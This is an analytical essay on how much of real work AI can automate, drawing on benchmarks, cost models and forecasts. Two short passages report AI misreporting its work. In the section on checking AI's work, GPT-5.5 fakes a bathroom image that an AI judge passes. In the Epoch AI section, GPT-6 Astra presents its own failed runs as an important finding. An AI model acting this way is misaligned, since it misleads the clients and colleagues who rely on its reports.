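Automatic reviewers already check some of the code and can raise that limit, but a model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it. Anthropic has also found that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, which adds pressure on the people who choose among them.

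Computing power is a harder limit to get around. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power has also grown a lot since 2025. Even so, it remained scarce. That month, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, and the computing power devoted to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because experiments on other models immediately made up for about 85% of the drop.

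Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether computing power would limit progress. Better software alone probably can't set off runaway progress if the computing power needed to test an idea grows in proportion to the largest models, but it might if small experiments can predict what will work at full size. Large training runs can also take three months or more, however quickly agents finish the work before and after. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell which ones the analysis considered.

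### Would this work in other industries?

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. The research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Doing it faster gives a company a large competitive advantage. AI companies also know their own work well and have unmatched data about it. A builder of narrow AI for insurers or hospitals would start with fewer of these advantages.

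One reason to expect the gains to spread is that much of automating any job is programming. The team that automated warranty claims had to write software to clean two million records, train a model and compare its answers. An agent that has learned this kind of work at an AI company can also do it for an insurer, and the insurer can rent the same model. Many other offices keep digital records, and some of their tasks have answers that a program can check, such as whether two accounts agree.

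Computer security has most of the same features, and AI has already had a large effect there. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Glasswing project, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The difficulty then became repairing them fast enough. Finding a flaw is a digital task, and exploiting the flaw confirms that it is real, but a repair has to reach every organisation that runs the software, each with its own systems and schedules.

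Feedback is a bigger obstacle in other fields. In insurance, for example, AI agents' mistakes take a long time to come to light. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive results from the real world, and Anthropic also accepts that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. An insurer also can't let an agent learn by trying a thousand bad rules on real claims, because the mistakes would harm customers.

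Work isn't necessarily easy to automate just because it is done on a computer. In November 2026, Epoch AI announced in *Our latest work* that none of six leading models had met its standard for an employee on real tasks from its own research, although the institute works mostly on computers. Within OpenAI, the use of coding agents has grown faster among researchers than in other teams. Access can't be the whole explanation, because those teams have the same models and the same employer. The other teams may have less programming to do.

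AI companies can also get data and expertise more easily when they automate their own work. If an agent needs to find out why an earlier training run failed, the company has the records and staff who can explain them. An outside company automating insurance claims would have to persuade an insurer to share private claims, then find adjusters who can identify which past decisions were mistakes. The insurer already has the records and adjusters, so it could do this itself, but it would have to learn much of what AI companies know about building and testing these systems.

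Finally, AI companies can afford to spend a lot on AI for each worker. OpenAI's median of $600 a day is about $150,000 over 250 working days at customer prices. That may be worth it if it makes a highly paid researcher twice as productive, but it is more than most claims adjusters earn. Falling prices would help, and a finished claims program should need much less AI than the research that produced it. But the agents that build the automation could still cost too much for a job that only a few people do.

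## How much of real jobs AI can do

A claims adjuster does many things that nobody would write down as a task, such as phoning a garage that never answers email, dealing with a customer who sent photographs of the wrong car, or handling disputed windscreen claims differently this month because a manager wants it. An insurer can afford to build a system that sorts claims because it has so many of them, but tasks like these come up rarely, and often in a single office. Most jobs include many small, local tasks, and many jobs include physical ones too. Full automation would have to cover all of them. Either narrow systems would have to become cheap enough to build even for rare tasks, or a general model would have to do those tasks without anyone building a system for each one.

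### One-off projects for paying clients

Clients often hire a freelancer for a job that comes up too rarely to justify an employee, so freelance projects are a useful sample of unusual computer work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include product design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed, and the work a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29. The median price was $200 and the mean was $633.

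An AI agent receives a project's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best of six agents produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files, an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches.

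Scores then rose very fast. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% and both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this gain alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can do work that AI previously could not.

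Better software around the models probably accounts for some of the rise. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

These results are good evidence that AI can do some long-tail tasks. One client, for example, wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, and nobody would build a narrow AI just for that. The agents are general models that attempted each project directly, so this progress did not depend on narrow AI becoming cheaper to build.

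It is hard to predict which small tasks AI can do. In coding, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across these projects. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Failed attempts also cost money. In July, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget on every project, 100 projects would have cost $15,000 and produced about 16 acceptable results. That is around $950 per acceptable result, more than the professionals charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, it would be about $360. The real figures would be lower because agents often stopped before they reached the limit, but neither figure includes the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

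Checking AI's work can be difficult. In the original study, human judges needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge that had been accurate on earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. The fake was obvious only to someone who opened the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to come from.

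Mazeika and colleagues also left a lot of work out of the index, including physical jobs, projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They chose projects whose briefs contained everything the worker needed to know, whereas in an ordinary job, finding that out can take much of the day.

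### When most of the work has to be right

A tax benchmark in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* gives a much lower figure. Surge AI supplies developers with training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding things that models do badly. The benchmark has 50 professional assignments on subjects such as partnerships, estates and international tax, with an average of about 36 files each. An agent has to search the client's records, notice problems the client may have missed, and produce work the client could rely on. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the requirements on a detailed list.

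The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%. The ranking has no result for Fable 5.2. The best scores on Surge AI's tests of healthcare and finance work were 48.3% and 42.5%, so tax seems to be unusually hard for these models.

An agent can have a low pass rate even when most of its work is right. Suppose an assignment has 40 points to get right, two mistakes are allowed, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each point right 85% of the time passes only about 5% of assignments. At 90% it passes 22%, and at 95% it passes 68%. Pass rates could therefore rise quickly after staying low for a long time. Until they do, an accountant has to check nearly everything, because nobody knows beforehand where the mistakes are.

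*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Staff graded the work as they would an employee's. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If a person made this mistake, the time spent on the experiment would be wasted, and colleagues might also act on the result.

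In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and the newer models also fell short. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step, and it didn't have to build a chart-making AI because a general model had become good enough.

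### Is a training pipeline for every small task worth building?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it.

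Patel thinks this reply misses what makes workers useful. Every laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so a model trained for one may not work in another. The same laboratory will soon have another small task, which would need its own data, training and testing. A person can learn each task from a few comments and some practice. Patel estimates that a worker does a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge, and these differ from person to person and from day to day. He concludes that no set of skills fixed in advance could automate even one whole job.

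He also points out that AI companies buy large numbers of training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises skills such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that there would be little point in teaching models these skills beforehand if they were about to learn on the job as people do. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he writes that the companies hope practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems, including ones the model never practised.

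AI could build the small pipelines itself. Patel's objection is about cost, and the cost is falling. In the PostTrainBench run described earlier, an agent trained a small model for around $30, the cost of 36 minutes of the biologist's time if that time costs $50 an hour. At that price, a task that takes several hours in total might be worth automating, even for a single laboratory.

More ambitious training would cost more. A post from Redwood Research gives a rough guess of $10 to $1,000 in computing costs for reinforcement learning on one hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 practice attempts. A reader objected that companies would probably want around 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the same price per attempt. The reader also asked how anyone could simulate work that takes a month and involves other people. Several thousand dollars would be trivial for a task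 that every accountant does, but far too much for one that only a single biologist does.

The biologist also has to help. Suppose the model needs 300 labelled dots and each takes ten seconds to label. That is 50 minutes of expert work, worth about $42, which is more than the $30 training run. She then has to check the results, and somebody has to notice when the laboratory changes its stain. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce this time. A builder could reduce it by learning from fewer examples or by watching her work, but a system that could do this for any task would be learning on the job, much as Patel says it must.

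Companies could also share most of the cost by specialising a model in stages. A supplier could train one model to recognise cells in general, and each laboratory would then train it only on what is specific to that laboratory. Patel agrees that it makes sense to teach widely used tools once, in advance, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The disagreement is partly about how much training each company would still need to do.

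Patel also considers an indirect route. Companies might use today's laborious training to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to make AI learn like a person. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. Tests since then haven't settled this. Agents have matched a company's own release of a small model, but mostly by combining methods that people had already invented.

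A trial in an ordinary workplace could do more to decide between Patel and his critics. Researchers could put an AI that builds narrow AI in a laboratory or a claims office for six months, without choosing its tasks beforehand. They would record how many minutes people spent explaining, labelling and correcting for each new task, and compare the total cost with that of doing the work by hand and that of giving a general model written notes. If the human time per task fell toward zero, even for tasks that came up only a few times, the case that pipelines can be built with little human effort would look strong. If it stayed at about an hour, automation would be limited to tasks that recur often enough to save more time than that.

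The comparison with written notes matters because a general model may make many pipelines unnecessary before anyone builds them. Price still limits the use of general models in place of pipelines. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) observes that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. The paper's benchmark deliberately focuses on fields where the strongest AI is most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and omits industries such as real estate. That is sensible for comparing the best models, but it leaves much ordinary work untested.

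### Why the last errors cost most

Even when it pays to build an AI system for a task, it may not pay to automate the whole task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied this for computer vision tasks, which involve looking at things and classifying them. In their model, a company chooses how accurate a system to pay for, and people do the work the system doesn't do. The cheapest choice may be no automation, partial automation or full automation.

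Accuracy gets expensive because each improvement needs much more data and computing than the last. Roughly,

error rate is proportional to *D*^(−α),

where *D* is the amount of training data and α is usually well below 1. If α is about 0.3, the error rate halves each time the data grows tenfold. In an invented example, 1,000 pictures give a 10% error rate, 10,000 give 5%, 100,000 give 2.5%, and a million give 1.25%. The first improvement takes 9,000 extra pictures and prevents five mistakes per hundred cases. The last takes 900,000 and prevents only 1.25.

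Li and colleagues also had to estimate how much human time an imperfect system saves. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an inspector has to choose among *n* equally likely categories, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, which is 3 bits for eight categories. A system that reliably narrows the choice to two leaves 1 bit. If the time to decide is proportional to the uncertainty, the system saves two thirds of the inspector's time, even though the inspector still makes every final decision.

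They applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations, using accuracy requirements from a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts. When each firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the saving comes from partial automation. The 11% covers only visual tasks, so it is weak evidence about jobs as a whole.

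The share rises substantially if one supplier can sell the same system to every firm that needs it, because the firms split the development cost. Companies that adopt a system then typically automate the large majority of the task. Cheaper development should have a similar effect because it lowers the same fixed cost, but it would not flatten the accuracy curve unless the builder also learned more from each example.

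Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be permanent. This is convincing for a given learning method and a task with high standards, but less so as a prediction for all time, because a better general model starts with fewer errors and may need little or no extra training, as Epoch AI's charts illustrate. Still, if people keep doing even a small part of many essential tasks, the economy's gain from automating the rest is limited under the bottleneck formula.

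### Deciding and delivering

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect that people will keep a share of the work. They describe software development and many other kinds of knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich." AI shrinks the middle layer, which in software is writing the code. They argue that the other two layers resist automation in a way that more capable models alone can't overcome. They think there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of ability, even in fields with few legal barriers.

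Even if an AI agent could write the code for an insurer's new claims website in an hour, people would first have to agree whether the site should encourage customers to claim online or direct complicated cases to the phone. Two departments could spend a month arguing about that, and faster coding would not shorten the argument. Afterwards, someone would have to connect the site to the old payment system, persuade the claims staff to use it, and take responsibility when a payment goes missing.

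The Remote Labor Index mostly measures the middle layer. The client has already decided what to commission, and the deliverable only has to satisfy a judge who imagines being that client. An AI could therefore score 100% while people still did a lot of deciding and delivering. Similarly, agents at AI companies write most of the code while people choose most of the goals.

Patel had already criticised this kind of argument six months earlier. He says AI has had limited effects because the models lack the necessary abilities, not because technology takes time to spread. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants quickly find a place in a new economy, and that an equally capable AI could do the same. Patel thinks such an AI would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and files within minutes. It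 would also be less risky than a new hire, because the employer could copy an AI that had already done the job well.

This criticism is strongest for the parts of deciding and delivering that are skills people learn, such as working out what a client really wants, explaining a new system and spotting a bad plan. In Epoch AI's tests, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, which looks like a lack of ability that later models might overcome.

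Authority is different, because a model doesn't acquire it by giving better advice. An insurer's directors, for example, decide how much risk to take because the owners and the law have given them that role. Some person or company also has to be responsible when a system fails. But neither requires many people. One director could approve plans that AI agents drew up for work that once needed fifty engineers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right only about authority, people would still have a role in software work, but perhaps a small one.

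Employment figures alone couldn't settle this dispute, because cheaper software could create enough demand to keep engineers busy even if AI took over much of the deciding. A better measure would be how many hours people spend on deciding and delivering per finished product, and whether those hours fall when the models improve but the company's procedures stay the same.

### Physical work

Even an AI that could do every computer task would leave much of most jobs undone. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, since they involve many tasks besides using a computer. A nurse, for example, may update records for an hour and spend the rest of the shift with patients.

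Robots are getting better at work outside fixed routines. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is impressive for a real factory, but production lines have little room for error. If the rate applied to individual parts, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on 40, and someone would have to be nearby to fix the mistakes.

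General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had several of them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model people mostly use for writing and code. But a home robot that failed four times in ten would be more trouble than it was worth, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real objects.

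One result in Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is less favorable to the idea of automating work with narrow AI. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the model had improved even on robot tasks it was not explicitly trained on. If this continues, general models could overtake specialists in physical work as they already have in some office work.

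Patel considers robotics mainly a learning problem. With very little practice, a person can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware must already be fairly capable. Because AI learns more slowly, companies have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Robots will still cost money, however good the software becomes. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and lasts five years. If it does one rare task for an hour a week, it works 260 hours in total and costs about $190 an hour, before repairs and electricity. If it can do many tasks and works 40 hours a week, it costs less than $5 an hour. Cheap software for each task would therefore not be enough to automate the long tail of physical tasks. Each robot would also have to do many of them, because garages and hospital wards won't buy a separate machine for each small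 job.

Most factories where robots make robots have large volumes, fixed layouts and parts designed for machines to handle. A plumber, by contrast, works in a different house every day, often around earlier plumbers' mistakes. A violin maker's work hardly changes from one workshop to the next, but there are so few violin makers that developing a robot for them might never pay.

### Work that people keep for people

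Some jobs might stay human even if a machine could do them well. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make a health insurer's decisions about medical necessity. AI may help with the review, but it can't refuse treatment on its own. In the same year, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may use it for administrative work. Many countries would also be reluctant to let a machine serve as a judge or legislator.

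Laws like these restrict who may do a job but don't make it technically harder, so they are compatible with full automation, which doesn't require machines to replace anyone. They can still delay evidence of what AI can do. An insurer that may not let AI refuse treatment can't build up a record of how well AI would make those decisions, although it could compare the AI's recommendations with the physicians' decisions.

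Customers' preferences are harder to classify. Some people want a human therapist because they expect better help, and they might change their minds if an AI proved more effective. Others want another person to know and care about their troubles. For them, human attention is part of what they are buying, so identical advice from an AI would not be the same service. The same is true of much live music and sport. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters play each other, even though computers play better.

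If work of this kind counts, machines can never do every job, however capable they become. How much of it remains would depend on what people were willing to pay for a human. If an AI therapist cost a twentieth as much as a human one, many clients who prefer a person might still choose the machine, and others who could never afford therapy would get some. Preferences can also change with experience. Buildings kept lift operators for decades after automatic lifts became available, partly because passengers felt uneasy without an operator, but hardly anyone misses them today.

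## What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents, surveyed in autumn 2023, had recently published at one of six leading venues and made up 15% of those contacted. The team asked what machines could do, not whether anyone would adopt them, and told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The dates respondents forecast are now mostly of historical interest, but the survey contains a puzzle that matters for narrow AI.

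### Every task or every occupation

In one group, 1,714 researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Another 774 estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built" to do each one better and more cheaply than people. Each person gave three dates with probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

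| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines beat people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines could be built for every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Earlier surveys found even larger gaps than 69 years at the 50% mark. In 2022, the dates were 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which 352 researchers put the automation of every occupation 122 years away, more than 70 years after the date for every task.

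The answers should be close, because an occupation is made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a claims adjuster's tasks, including fitting the others together. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. It could be earlier, because the question about occupations requires only that somebody could build the machines.

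That wording is also close to a question about narrow AI, because it allows a different machine for each occupation and none of the machines has to exist yet. An AI that could build a good system for any job on request would meet the definition before it had built any of them. But a single AGI that could do every job would meet it too, so the question covers both routes without distinguishing them. The 69 years is therefore not researchers' estimate of how much slower the narrow route is.

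Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. The second group had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions. Only the first group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this would explain most of the gap only if researchers thought such a disruption very likely.

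The later date may be more reliable because people gave it after thinking about real jobs, but one very hard example can dominate a person's answer. The jobs they named as the last to be automated were most often "computer and mathematical" ones, an area where AI has since advanced especially fast. Some may have reasoned that an AI able to do AI research would soon be able to do everything else.

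Researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Those who named the year when machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task put it 17 years away. For those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the answers implied 34 years. The forecasts were also inconsistent with one another. Researchers thought AI would need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task.

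A third wording of the question gives dates in between. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could do. The median respondent thought it was already 21.5%, expected 60% within ten years, and gave even odds of 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%, which fits the economists' concern about the final few per cent.

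AI Impacts, the research project that runs the large survey, combines the two questions in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and recommends reporting a range. The range runs from a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This is a better summary than either median because it shows how unsure the researchers were.

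AI Impacts' newer edition of the survey, from December 2024, is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Even its answers predate most of the agents in the controlled tests described earlier.

### Two forecasts about AI research

The best-known forecasts of 2026 are about AI research, not occupations in general. In May, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. He bases this on public evidence of AI doing engineering work at AI companies and in tests. He expects the first example within a year or two, probably with a smaller model, because the largest models are expensive and take many people to make.

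Clark's main doubt was about creativity. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished experts, and Clark took the lack of anything as striking in the ten years since as weak evidence against creative AI. He argued that an uncreative AI could still improve itself, only more slowly. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which weakens his doubt about creativity. But AI research is messier than mathematics, and testing a promising idea may require an expensive experiment.

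The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, went further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. AI meets their definition if a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The November definition differs from Clark's, which requires an AI that can do the work without people, though it could be slower than they are. Suppose a company's AI could make 10 units of progress a month alone, its people could make 8 without AI, and both together could make 15. The AI would be superhuman by the November definition, but the company would lose a third of its progress if it dismissed its staff.

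Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They describe this as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so nurses and plumbers would still do much of their jobs.

They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| What they extended or modelled | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
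| AI's effect on researchers' output, as staff report it | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share evidence. The largest single influence was METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. If progress is *p* times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a share *a* of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to

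1 + *a*(*p* − 1).

METR's central figures give the 1.7 mentioned earlier. With AI's share kept at 80%, METR's range for *p*, 1.3 to 3, would give 1.24 to 2.6. The share is also uncertain. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that METR called it a guess.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories in which this had happened. That is reasonable if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but a surprise of this size could also mean that the model is wrong. They could not settle on an explanation.

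The forecast had also moved quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported that the group's expectations had barely changed. At that point Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Changing a forecast after new evidence is sensible, but one that can move this far in three months could move back if METR revised its estimate.

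### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

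Todd included his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

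The researchers in the December 2024 survey did much worse on mathematics. Their median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected a robot to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI solved such a problem. If the solution is right, they probably misjudged the order of these tasks as well as the speed of progress, since the humanoid robot that Google DeepMind announced two months later was only packing car parts.

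Some forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts mostly good. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Those who expected transformative AI soon did about as well as those who expected it much later, so accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-range view is better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* had earlier reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the researchers' expectations "just right" overall.

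By contrast, the AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the project's scenario. By July the figure was nearer 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

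### From benchmarks and revenue to jobs

AI has improved on benchmarks faster than forecast, which is a good reason to expect earlier automation of work that resembles the benchmarks. Much of AI research resembles them, which supports taking Clark's forecast seriously. The case is weaker for nurses and head teachers, whose results take longer to judge. Todd's record doesn't cover robots in homes or whether an AI can build a system for an unfamiliar job.

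Revenue is closer to ordinary work because customers pay for what they find useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion by July. That is still well under 1% of what the world's employers spend on labour. A company may also pay for AI that helps its staff without doing any whole job, so revenue can grow a great deal while people remain necessary.

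Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or jobs by now, and he finds none. But AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the typical forecast of 4%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, counts one success and four failures among those it had settled by September. The successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they fit the pattern of forecasters underestimating test scores and overestimating how soon jobs would change.

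Slow change in employment makes a forecast about what AI could do hard to check, but doesn't refute it. An AI's score on a mathematics test is available within days, while an AI that seems able to replace an insurance office might go unused for years, or prove unable to do the job once someone tried it.

### What expert opinion can settle

A survey can show what informed people believe and how widely they disagree. Averaging many answers cancels out individual errors but not shared ones, and AI researchers share a background. They know a lot about models and usually much less about what a claims adjuster does. Clark and other company insiders see more of the technology, but they also have a stake in how people regard it.

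The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel that Todd joined, had to correct its report of a question about rapid AI progress by 2030, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would later say the world most resembled the rapid scenario, but the report presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. These quantities are different because if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 23% even if nobody thought the scenario would happen.

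No published forecast appears to give separate odds for the narrow and general routes. Clark and the AI Futures Project expect AI research to be automated first, and the AI Futures Project expects very general AI to follow. Either route would count under the survey's question about occupations. To separate them, forecasters could estimate when an AI builder will be able to produce an acceptable system for each of a hundred randomly chosen jobs, within a fixed budget and with no more human help than a new employee gets. They could also estimate when a single general model will be able to do the same jobs without anyone building anything for them. An earlier date for the AI builder would at least show that forecasters expect the narrow route to get there first.
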